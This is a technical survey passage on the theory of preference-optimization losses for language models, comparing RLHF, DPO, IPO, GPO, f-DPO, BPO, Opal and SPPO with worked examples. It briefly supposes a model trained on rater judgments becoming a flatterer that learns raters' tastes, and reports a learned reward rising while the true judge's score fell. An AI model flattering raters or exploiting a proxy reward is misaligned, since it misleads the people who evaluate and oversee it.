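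However, a KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows a similar effect for whole problem-solving strategies. If the best strategy's reward is 1 higher than every other's and the reference policy uses it 1% of the time, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy uses it at least 99.5% of the time.

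In such cases a collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem the developers set, and a better optimizer would only reach it more reliably. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the target. Two responses have equal posterior probability when r + β · log π_ref is the same for both, so their method, MARA, raises the reward of good responses that the reference policy makes unlikely. They report greater diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

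### One target, several algorithms

Korbak, Perez and Buckley separate the choice of which distribution the model should have from the choice of how to approach it, two decisions that reinforcement learning tends to merge. A method can fail because its target distribution does not express what people want, or because its algorithm ends far from a good target. PPO approaches the posterior by training a network to reduce the reverse KL divergence, while rejection sampling does so without changing the network. DPO has the same target posterior when the conditions for its equivalence with RLHF hold, but it learns from comparisons instead of a separate reward model.

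Distributional policy gradients (DPG) train a policy π toward an explicitly chosen target distribution by minimizing forward KL. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) show that the DPG gradient resembles that of reinforcement learning with a reward of P(y)/π(y), where P is the unnormalized target. The resemblance is only formal, because there is nothing to maximize. The average of this reward over responses from π is the sum of P over all responses, which is the same for every policy that gives each response some probability.

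Korbak, Perez and Buckley use DPG in their case against reinforcement learning as a framework. They argue that maximizing reward without minimizing divergence makes models degenerate, whereas minimizing divergence without maximizing reward, as DPG does, works about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that calling it reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". But the two objectives are identical, so the Bayesian account is a redescription by the same standard. Its advantage is that it also covers DPG and methods that sample without training.

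Algorithms with nearly the same target can produce very different policies. Dymetman gives an example with 27 possible three-token sequences, nine of which are correct because their first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the target. At β = 0.1, minimizing reverse KL put 97% of the probability on a single correct sequence. The policy that minimized forward KL, with the reference conditioned on correctness as its target, stayed much closer to that target's spread of answers, but only 39% of its output was correct, compared with about 35% for the reference. Korbak cites 2023 experiments by Go and colleagues that found a similar trade-off between alignment and diversity in language models when the target was fixed and the divergence varied.

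### Sampling from the posterior without training the model

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, applied the Bayesian account to models whose weights they could not change. Their method has the model make several attempts at a task in parallel. At chosen steps, a smaller network estimates how much reward each attempt will go on to earn, and the method drops some of the weaker attempts and duplicates stronger ones. If the estimates were exact, the distribution of surviving attempts would approach the posterior as the number of attempts grew.

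With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the model and 15 parallel attempts, the average scores were as follows.

| Task | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain over a single attempt came from making 15 attempts and keeping the best. In the crafting game, the method did worse than this baseline. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at the game that the smaller network had too little varied data to learn from, and so it discarded promising attempts. Weaker models gained more in this game. Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.54 with the method and 0.30 with the best of 15. On the science tasks, with Qwen-2.5-3B as the model, the method beat published scores for GRPO training once it used 25 attempts.

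These results show that the posterior is a useful target even for someone who cannot train the model, but not that the method and GRPO arrive at the same policy. The smaller network predicts average future reward, which is simpler than the quantity the theory requires, and the reported scores are for the highest-reward attempt, not a random draw from the posterior. Hwang and colleagues also treat the environment's behaviour as part of the prior, so if the environment is random, their target favours lucky outcomes, as in the gamble example.

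### Changing the penalty changes the target

Changing the divergence between the policy and a fixed target leaves the ideal optimum where it was. Changing the divergence in the penalty moves the target itself. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the usual objective with one that penalizes the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). The optimum of the second objective is

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

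where λ is a number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy makes two responses equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.25, the better response gets 89% under the forward penalty and 98% under the reverse one. The forward-penalty optimum is not the posterior for the likelihood exp(r/β), so the two penalties define different problems.

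A forward-KL penalty does not necessarily preserve variety. Minimizing forward KL to a target spreads probability over all of the target, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that training with a forward-KL penalty does not minimize the forward KL to its optimal policy, and that this optimal policy can also concentrate on few responses when β is low. More variety is not always better, either. In mathematics training with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse penalty worked better, probably because the forward penalty kept the responses more random than was useful.

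### Whether reward is evidence

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes probabilistic inference as making sense of uncertain data with Bayes' rule. In the second stage of RLHF, developers assume that O = 1 rather than observing it, and work out which responses would then be probable. RLHF's real observations are people's comparisons, which are used in the first stage to train the reward model. The Bayesian derivation takes that model as given.

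β also has no counterpart in ordinary inference, because it lets a developer choose how many times to count the same evidence, which a statistician can't do. By the rule from Chen and colleagues, if 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, training to the optimum at β = 1 multiplies its odds against the second by 1.5. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, as though ten independent pieces of evidence had each favoured the first response to the same degree. Training to the optimum twice with the same reward and β, using the first result as the reference policy for the second run, gives the same policy as a single run with half the β.

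Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings. Dymetman shows that β describes the intended result poorly, because the value needed depends on the reference model. For 90% of a model's answers to be correct at the optimum, β must be 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman suggests specifying the desired percentage and deriving β from it.

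Developers could make the Bayesian reading more literal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking people how probable it is that a response has some property and using the log of their answer as the reward. At β = 1, the training target would then be the reference model's distribution over responses, conditioned on the response having that property as those people judge it. Many ordinary rewards don't correspond to such a clear condition. For example, rewarding a model for images that raters find beautiful might condition it on the world being more beautiful, or on the images coming from a flatterer who has learned the raters' tastes.

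### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Any policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy π_ref is the exact posterior for its own implicit reward, r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). For this reward, exp(r/β) equals π/π_ref, so multiplying it by the prior π_ref gives π, with Z(x) = 1. The policy is therefore also the unique optimum of the KL-regularized objective with this reward.

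The condition is easy to meet, because language models normally give every sequence of tokens nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model gives a polite and a rude response 0.5 each, and a faulty training run changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The resulting policy is optimal at β = 1 for rewards of −1.61 and 0.59. A model trained with SimPO, which uses no reference policy, and a model with randomly changed weights are also each the posterior for some reward.

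Any two methods therefore "both perform Bayesian inference" in this loose sense, so the description is no evidence that they agree. If they have the same reference policy, their posteriors are equal only when their values of r/β differ by a constant that depends only on the prompt. The division into prior and evidence is also a choice. Levine notes that a non-uniform prior can be absorbed into the reward, so the same policy is also the posterior for a uniform prior and a different reward.

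With a KL penalty, a reward for single texts can also define a goal about the proportion of texts with some feature. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say that such a reward cannot do this, and give the example of a model half of whose texts should mention women. That is right for reward maximization alone. But if 20% of the reference model's texts mention women, adding a KL penalty and a bonus of β · log 4 for those texts makes the posterior proportion exactly half. The developer has to know the 20% figure to find this bonus and must recalculate it for every new reference model. DPG's advantage here is that developers can specify the desired proportion directly.

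The Bayesian account can be tested only when the reward and β are fixed independently of the trained policy. If training has reached the optimum, plotting log(π/π_ref) against the reward for many responses to one prompt gives a straight line with slope 1/β. Departures from the line show where the trained policy differs from the optimum.

Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible but uncertain that RLHF produces a predictive model conditioned on some description of the text, rather than, for instance, an agent that pursues reward. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, and Korbak distinguishes it from the theorem about the optimum. The hypothesis concerns how the model produces its responses, and therefore how it will behave on new prompts. If it concerned only the probabilities of responses to a given set of prompts, it would be almost trivially true, since a suitable reward always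 exists. Hubinger and colleagues cite trained models' loss of variety as one piece of evidence that real training departs from the Bayesian optimum. Later work by GX-Chen and colleagues weakens that evidence, because the posterior itself can have very little variety when β is small.

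## General families that contain many preference losses

IPO was introduced as a member of a family that also includes RLHF and DPO, and researchers have since built several more families. Each family fixes part of the training recipe and varies the rest. In a few, all members have the same ideal optimum, but in most, the optimum differs between members.

### ΨPO: how much a preference counts

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a contest. For a given prompt, the policy π writes a response y, and an opponent with a fixed distribution μ writes y′. If P(y beats y′) is the probability that a person prefers y, the ΨPO objective is

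E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − τ · KL(π‖π_ref)

where τ plays the part of β. The KL penalty is fixed, while Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The optimal policy has the same form as in RLHF:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / Z

Here g(y), the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) over the opponent's responses, takes the place of the reward.

Setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) turns each preference probability into log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), so their average, g(y), is the reward r(y) minus a constant, and the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. If preferences don't follow this model, the average log-odds can differ from the rewards that RLHF and DPO fit.

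IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, so g(y) is the average win rate of y against the opponent. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore describes IPO as RLHF with a different reward and takes the reference policy as the opponent. The choice of Ψ matters most for lopsided preferences. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. IPO's Ψ increases by 0.009 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

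To train on comparisons directly, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use a property of the optimum. For any two responses, the difference

ρ = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))

must equal (g(y) − g(y′))/τ. The average win rates are unknown, so they replace g(y) − g(y′) with a single label, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. For any one pair this is the wrong target, but they prove that the errors cancel over the whole dataset if both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ. Using every pair in both orders then gives the IPO loss, (ρ − 1/(2τ))², with y as the winner.

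Because its target 1/(2τ) is finite, IPO avoids the problem that DPO has with unanimous labels. If people always prefer the first of two responses and the reference policy gives both equal probability, IPO gives the first a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

### IPO and DPO on the same three responses

In the earlier example, people prefer A to B with probability 16/17, A to C with probability 32/33, and B to C with probability 2/3. Suppose the opponent writes each response a third of the time. Counting A against itself as half a win, A's average win rate is

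(1/2 + 16/17 + 32/33)/3 ≈ 0.804

The averages for B and C are 0.408 and 0.288. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, IPO's optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.440, 0.297 and 0.263, compared with 0.914, 0.057 and 0.029 under DPO's policy at β = 1.

Both methods rank the responses in the same order, and a smaller τ would make IPO's policy favor A more strongly. But no value of τ makes the two policies identical. Under IPO, the gap in log-probability between A and B is 3.28 times the gap between B and C, and changing τ multiplies both gaps by the same number, so this ratio is fixed. Under DPO, the ratio is 4. The policies can still be close. At τ = 0.14, IPO gives A about 92%, B 5% and C 2%.

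IPO's optimum also depends on the opponent. If the opponent produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the ratio of the gaps rises from 3.28 to 7.6. The result of minimizing the IPO loss also depends on which pairs people compare, because the loss matches the IPO objective only when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. If people compare only A with B and B with C, equally often, minimizing the loss gives a ratio of 2.65. DPO's ratio remains 4 in both cases, because these preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

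DPO and IPO rank responses the same way because both implicit rewards order them by average win rate. For DPO, this is because each response's average win rate under the fitted preference probabilities matches its real one at the minimum of the loss, and the fitted win rate rises with the implicit reward. DPO's ranking follows average win rate even without Bradley-Terry preferences, as long as the pairs are independent draws from μ and DPO's loss has a minimum.

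Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report an apparent exception with four responses, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1. IPO favoured the response that beat each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favoured one that beat a single rival 99% of the time and usually lost to the other two. Against an opponent drawn uniformly from the four responses, their average win rates are 0.69 and 0.50, so DPO's exact optimum on evenly sampled pairs would also favour the first response. The difference probably came from an uneven sample of pairs or from incomplete training.

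### GPO: which function of the margin

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, define a family called GPO by keeping DPO's margin and varying the function applied to it. The margin is m = βρ, with y_w as the first response and y_l as the second, and the loss is the average of f(m) over the data. The function f must be convex and slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by widening the margin. Tang and colleagues treat predicting a preference as binary classification, for which statisticians had already studied many losses.

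The table below shows six of their losses in this notation. The fourth column gives the margin that minimizes the average loss on a pair when a share p of people prefer the first response, where 1/2 < p < 1.

| Loss | Method | f(m) | Best margin | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | −log σ(m) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 2.20 |
| Squared | IPO (β = 2τ) | (m − 1)² | 2p − 1 | 0.80 |
| Hinge | SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1.00 |
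| Truncated quadratic | new | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2p − 1 | 0.80 |
| Exponential | new | e^(−m) | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.10 |
| Savage | new | 1/(1 + e^m)² | log(p/(1 − p)) | 2.20 |

SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) originally included a supervised learning term, which GPO leaves out. The Savage loss is not convex everywhere, although Tang and colleagues list it with the convex losses.

Their equivalence theorem extends DPO's change of variables to any f. Minimizing the loss over policies gives the same optimum as fitting a reward model with the same f and then solving the KL-regularized objective. The theorem does not show that different choices of f give the same optimum. For example, SLiC's best margin is 1 whether 60% or 90% of people prefer the first response, while DPO's is 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%.

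Some members share an optimum. The Savage loss and the DPO loss have the same best margin for every pair, so under Bradley-Terry they have the same ideal optimum. The exponential loss at a given β has the same optimum as DPO at 2β. These losses still differ in how strongly they penalize a wrongly ranked pair. As the margin becomes very negative, the exponential loss grows exponentially, while the Savage loss levels off.

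Near the reference policy, the smooth members of the family resemble one another. For a small margin,

f(m) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · m + ½ f″(0) · m²

so each one behaves like the squared loss, with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This factor is 1/2 for DPO. As training continues, the losses diverge. Tang and colleagues trained small policies on three responses with one-sided labels at β = 1. With the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the policy ended up always choosing the top response, while the other three losses kept it closer to the uniform reference policy.

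Tang and colleagues also trained language models to summarize text. An 11-billion-parameter preference model both labeled the data and judged the results. All six losses traced similar curves of win rate against KL divergence, with similar peaks. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best near β = 1, and the others near β = 10. A separate test used human labels for training and the language model PaLM 2 as judge, and there every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1. Tang and colleagues conclude that choosing β well matters more than choosing f.

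The name "ΨPO" has been used for two different families. In the original ΨPO, Ψ acts on a preference probability. Raheja and Pochhi use the same name for GPO, in which Ψ acts on the margin. They describe KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as further special cases, but their theorem lists a function Ψ only for DPO, IPO and SLiC. *AMaPO* (2025) adds another margin framework, whose examples include ODPO, a variant of DPO that requires a wider margin when an external reward model rates the winner much higher than the loser.

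### Changing the divergence

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, keep the Bradley-Terry model and DPO's logistic loss but replace the KL penalty. Their method, f-DPO, uses penalties of the form

D(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · φ(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y)

and φ is a convex function. At the optimum, the reward equals β · φ′(u) plus a constant. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, which leaves the loss

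−log σ(β · φ′(u_w) − β · φ′(u_l))

Reverse KL has φ′(u) = log u + 1, which gives DPO. Forward KL has φ′(u) = −1/u. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, has φ′(u) = log(2u/(1 + u)).

The derivation requires that the reference policy give every response some probability and that φ′ be invertible and undefined at zero. These conditions rule out the chi-squared divergence, for which φ′(u) = 2(u − 1). Under a chi-squared penalty, the marginal penalty for lowering a response's probability stays finite all the way to zero. The best policy may therefore give some responses zero probability, and the loss then implies the wrong rewards for them. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the best policy never produces C, and the formula gives a reward gap of 0.11 between B and C instead of the true 0.69.

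Different divergences lead to different policies. All the policies below are optimal for the same preferences over three responses and a uniform reference policy, with β or τ equal to 1 and a uniform opponent for IPO.

| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | 0.976 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| DPO (reverse KL) | 0.914 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 0.809 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
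| IPO | 0.440 | 0.297 | 0.263 |

Adjusting β cannot make the forward-KL policy match DPO's. Under DPO's policy, A is 32 times as probable as C, and B is twice as probable as C. When β is set so that the forward-KL policy also makes A 32 times as probable as C, B is only 1.24 times as probable as C.

In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues vary a different divergence, the one that measures how far the trained policy is from its target. They keep DPO's optimal policy as the target. Their family includes DPO and EXO, the algorithm of Ji and colleagues. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) say in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* that the exact version of f-PO needs a learned reward model and an estimate of Z(x), and that the pairwise version, which takes less computation, no longer guarantees the optimal policy.

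Kim and colleagues propose a family called BPO that avoids this problem. It compares the odds of each preference in the data with the odds implied by the policy. Given enough model capacity, every member has the same optimum as DPO. One member, in GPO's notation, is f(m) = e^(−m) − m, whose best margin is again log(p/(1 − p)). All members push the policy in the same direction on each pair, but they weight the pairs differently. In dialogue experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, members of BPO produced higher win rates and more varied responses than DPO. Kim and colleagues expect such differences because real training, with limited capacity and imperfect optimization, often misses the shared optimum.

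### Reward-aware Preference Optimization

Another family describes each method by the reward gap it aims for. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2025) trains the policy so that the gap between two responses' implicit rewards approaches a target, usually η times the gap in an explicit reward r*. The designer chooses the target, the measure of distance from it, the number of responses per prompt, and whether those responses come from a fixed dataset or the current policy.

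They study two distances. The first is the squared difference between the gaps. The second converts both gaps to preference probabilities with σ and takes the KL divergence of the policy's probability from the target's. Either distance is zero only when the gaps match, so two versions with the same r*, β and η have the same ideal optimum, that of RLHF with the reward η · r*.

IPO corresponds to the squared distance with a fixed target. DPO corresponds to the KL distance with a target gap that, for each individual label, is infinite in favour of the winner. When a share p of the labels favour one response and the rest favour the other, the average loss equals, up to a constant, the KL distance from the finite target log(p/(1 − p)). To include SimPO, Sun and colleagues have to set its target margin to zero and use a "reference policy" that is not a valid probability distribution.

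The family also extends to reinforcement learning. With the squared distance, η = 1 and responses sampled from the current policy, the gradient matches that of RLOO up to a constant factor. RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the others sampled for the same prompt. PPO is outside the family because it assigns credit to individual tokens, while this framework works with whole responses.

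Sun and colleagues used the framework to vary one choice at a time. They trained models to satisfy the preferences of a 340-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the judge. For each of 120,000 prompts, the starting model wrote several responses, and the team paired the highest-reward response with another chosen at random. The table gives win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts from the same source. The online runs used four responses per prompt, and the offline runs used two.

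| Method | Responses | Reward | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Offline | Judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | Offline | Judge | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | Offline | Judge | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| KL distance | Offline | Judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Squared distance | Offline | Judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| KL distance | Online | Judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared distance (RLOO) | Online | Judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
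| KL distance | Online | Learned | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Squared distance (RLOO) | Online | Learned | 57.3% | 52.6% |

In offline training, the two distances produced win rates about six points apart at both model sizes, despite having the same target gaps. This is evidence that a shared ideal optimum does not guarantee equally good models, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance, because Sun and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately. The 70B figures also come from single runs.

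The source of the reward made a much larger difference. When online training used a reward model learned from the preference pairs instead of the judge, the 8B model's win rate with the KL distance fell from 78.6% to 57.3%. The learned reward kept rising during training while the judge's reward fell. Using four responses rather than two in offline training made no significant difference, but repeating the training did. After three rounds of online training, the 70B model won 93.8% of comparisons on a separate set of prompts.

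### DPO Unchained

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far DPO can be generalized without losing its theoretical justification. Its framework is based on proper losses. A loss for probability forecasts is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects the lowest loss from reporting 70%. A method in this framework has three parts.

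1. A proper loss determines the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The penalty is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. The log loss gives the KL divergence.
2. An increasing function F describes human choice. The probability of choosing y over y′ is F(u(y) − u(y′)), where u measures how much people value a response. F(z) + F(−z) may be less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that a person declines to choose, which Bradley-Terry does not allow.
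3. A second proper loss, for two outcomes, turns these choice probabilities into the training loss ψ.

DPO uses the log loss in both places and the logistic function for F. Zhou and colleagues write that DPO "occupies a tiny and very specific place" in the framework. Their main theorem shows that for any strictly increasing ψ and any choice function F, some proper loss connects the two. Designers therefore do not have to justify a training loss with a particular model of human choice, and the loss does not have to be convex.

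Even with this connection, training may not recover the true preference percentage. The margin that training reaches depends on ψ and the labels, not on F. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response in a pair, and a designer combines DPO's logistic loss with a choice function based on the normal distribution. Training still reaches a margin of log 9, or 2.20, which this choice function converts into a predicted preference of 98.6%. A proper loss has two halves, one for each outcome, and the theorem supplies a loss with ψ as one half. Preference training applies ψ to both outcomes, so it recovers the true percentage only when ψ and F match.

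The framework covers SimPO's target margin and several other variants of DPO, but not all of the earlier families. It requires the loss to keep falling as the margin grows, which excludes IPO's squared loss. The version of IPO that Zhou and colleagues list is instead flat beyond the target. The framework also excludes f-DPO. With more than two responses, the log loss is the only proper loss that scores each response by its own probability alone, so a method that abandons the KL divergence must also give up that simple form.

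To try out an unexplored part of the framework, Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with three versions of a non-convex loss. The resulting models won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons against a model trained with the exponential loss, averaged over two runs. These results suggest that non-convex losses can work, but the differences are too small and the runs too few to show that they work better.

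### What a broad framework proves

Zhou and colleagues take the breadth of their framework as a sign that there is wide freedom in designing methods. They argue that existing methods cluster in a small region around DPO and leave most of the possibilities untried. Raheja and Pochhi use three axes to describe much the same methods, and treat their diversity as only apparent.

A common formula can be written for any two losses, so neither conclusion follows from its existence. The number of losses in a family is also a poor measure of variety. BPO contains infinitely many losses that share a single ideal optimum, but three members of f-DPO gave three different policies for the same preferences. A large unexplored region might contain many losses that produce almost identical models, or many that produce bad ones.

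The frameworks prove more when a theorem holds for every member. BPO's theorem shows that its losses share an optimum, and GPO's shows that each direct loss has a two-stage counterpart. In ΨPO, any bounded Ψ keeps the KL penalty effective when preferences are unanimous. This result distinguishes IPO, whose Ψ is bounded, from DPO, whose Ψ is unbounded, within the same family.

Zhou and colleagues also observe that the large majority of DPO's successors still rely explicitly on the Bradley-Terry model, and that many keep the KL penalty or DPO's log-ratios. The methods are not identical, but because they share these assumptions, their successes come from a narrow range of designs.

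## Procedures for deciding whether two losses are the same

A formula that covers several losses does not show which of them are the same. Gaikwad addresses this problem with an algorithm called Opal. For each preference loss, Opal returns either a standard form that can be compared with those of other methods or a numerical example showing that the loss has no such form. Opal makes some differences between methods easy to see, but several of its results conflict with the losses the methods actually use.

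### How Opal works

Opal scores each response, usually by its log-probability under the policy, and takes the margin between the preferred and dispreferred responses. It describes a method as a sequence of three operations on that margin.

- **Add** contributes a term for the first response minus the same term for the second. DPO uses it to subtract the log-probabilities under the reference policy.
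- **Reweight** multiplies the margin by a weight, such as β.
- **Link** applies a function to the result, such as DPO's logistic loss.

Gaikwad calls a method reducible if it meets three conditions.

1. Margins are transitive. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 3, then A must lead C by 5.
2. Weights are independent of the pair. They may vary from prompt to prompt, but not between pairs of responses to the same prompt.
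3. Links are strictly monotone, so a larger margin always counts as a stronger preference.

For a reducible method, Opal merges the added terms into one score per response, the weights into one number per prompt, and the links into one function. It then subtracts the average score, because adding a constant to every score leaves the margins unchanged. In the earlier example with three responses, this subtraction turns both the rewards and DPO's implicit rewards into 2.08, −0.69 and −1.39. These steps produce the canonical form, which Opal condenses into a short code, a hash. It counts two methods as equivalent if their hashes match.

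If a condition fails, Opal returns a witness that anyone can check by arithmetic. For example, it might return three margins around a cycle that do not sum to zero, which no assignment of a single score to each response could produce.

### The verdicts on 33 methods

Gaikwad applied Opal to 33 methods and found 25 of them reducible, with 14 distinct forms.

| Verdict | Methods |
|---|---|
| Same form as DPO | SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO, rDPO |
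| One shared form | SimPO, ORPO |
| One shared form | IPO, IPO-MD |
| A form of their own | 11 methods, including f-DPO and SLiC |
| Irreducible | GRPO, RLOO, KTO, WPO, BCO |
| Labelled irreducible, but out of scope | PPO-based RLHF, ReMax, RTO |

The largest class has ten members, including DPO. Gaikwad concludes that much of the apparent diversity comes from rephrasing a small set of objectives.

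Three of the eight "irreducible" methods, PPO, ReMax and RTO, violate none of the conditions. PPO and ReMax weight each sampled response by how well it scored, and RTO works token by token, so none of the three has a margin between two responses for Opal to analyse. Gaikwad acknowledges this. The "irreducible" label therefore does not contradict the theorem that RLHF and DPO share an ideal optimum. GRPO and RLOO also weight single responses, so by the same rule they should be out of scope too.

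### Which kind of sameness Opal tests

Gaikwad's definition of equivalence is close to what the introduction called the same ranking. The proof, however, wrongly assumes that methods with the same ordering have the same centred scores. For example, the scores (2, 0, −2) and (3, −1, −2) put three responses in the same order but are different canonical forms.

For two losses to have the same hash, they must also have the same link function. DPO and IPO both use the implicit reward as their score, so they would be equivalent if only the score mattered, but their hashes differ because their links do. The hash is the better test here because the two methods have different optimal policies.

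The unclear definition also affects a theorem about training. Gaikwad argues that two methods with the same canonical score push the policy in the same direction and share every stationary point. The logistic and exponential losses in the GPO family contradict this claim. They have the same score, but when 90% of people prefer one response, the logistic loss is minimized at a margin of 2.20 and the exponential loss at 1.10. At a margin of 1.5, a training step therefore widens the margin under the logistic loss and narrows it under the exponential loss. If equivalent methods must also share a link, the theorem is true but trivial.

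Some methods also pass conditions that they should fail. IPO's squared loss, (m − 1)², has the same value at margins of 0.5 and 1.5, so it is not monotone. The loss of cDPO, a version of DPO that treats a fixed share of the labels as wrong, is not monotone either. If that share is 10% and every label favours the same response, cDPO's best margin is 2.20, while DPO's is infinite. Opal still gives cDPO and DPO the same hash.

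SimPO and ORPO do not share a form either. SimPO's score is β times the log-probability of a response divided by its length. Gaikwad writes ORPO's score as the log-odds of the whole response, log(π/(1 − π)). Take a response of 10 tokens with log-probability −20 and another of 20 tokens with log-probability −30. SimPO scores the longer one higher, at −1.5β against −2β. ORPO scores the shorter one higher, at about −20 against −30, because the log-odds of a very small probability almost equal its logarithm.

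The original ORPO method uses the average probability per token, so it ranks responses the same way SimPO does, but their margins differ. Raising the average probability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.81 to ORPO's log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. In SimPO, the first change adds 0.12β and the second adds 0.69β, so no choice of β makes the margins match. ORPO also adds a supervised fine-tuning term to its loss.

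### Preferences that run in a circle

SPPO and Nash-MD are game-theoretic methods in which two players answer the same prompt and each tries to write the response that people prefer. Such methods replace reward maximization with a search for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Wu, Sun and colleagues chose this goal in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) because human preferences can form loops.

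Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.6, and C to A with probability 0.6. Against an opponent that produces the three responses with probabilities a, b and c, response A wins with probability 0.5a + 0.9b + 0.4c. At the equilibrium, each response wins half the time. That requires c = 4b and c = 4a, so the equilibrium is (a, b, c) = (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The equilibrium policy mostly produces C, the only response that usually beats A.

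*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* notes that DPO's optimum for such preferences generally has no closed form. It is easy to find numerically, however. If the data contain the three comparisons equally often, the best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are 0.42, −0.42 and 0. A ranks first because it beats B by a large margin. The table shows the resulting policies for a uniform reference policy and the strongest opponent's win rate against each. It also includes the equilibrium that Nash-MD seeks, in which a KL penalty with weight τ keeps both players near the reference.

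| Policy | A | B | C | Strongest opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (SPPO's goal) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 50% |
| Penalized equilibrium (Nash-MD), τ = 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.129 | 0.484 | 53% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 0.315 | 55% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 60% |

As the penalties shrink, the game methods approach the equilibrium and DPO approaches a policy that always produces A, which loses to C 60% of the time. A heavy penalty can hide this difference. At τ = 1, the penalized equilibrium also gives A the highest probability, with all three probabilities near one third.

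The optima differ even when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example with rewards of ln 32, ln 2 and 0, A usually beats both other responses, so the equilibrium without a penalty is to produce A every time, while the DPO optimum at β = 1 produces A 91% of the time.

Opal misses these differences because Gaikwad describes SPPO's loss as a Bradley-Terry comparison between two responses. The loss that Wu, Sun and colleagues propose is different, and they stress that it "does not rely on pairwise comparisons". In each round, the current policy π_t writes several responses, and a small preference model estimates how often each one would beat the others. Training then minimizes the average over those responses of

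[ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2) ]²

where η sets the size of the step. *RSPO* (2025) traces this loss to a classic update rule for games, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η · P(y beats π_t)) and then rescales the results to add up to one. The exact rule has log Z in place of η/2, where Z is the rescaling factor. Since a policy beats itself half the time on average, η/2 is never larger than log Z, and it is close to log Z when η is small.

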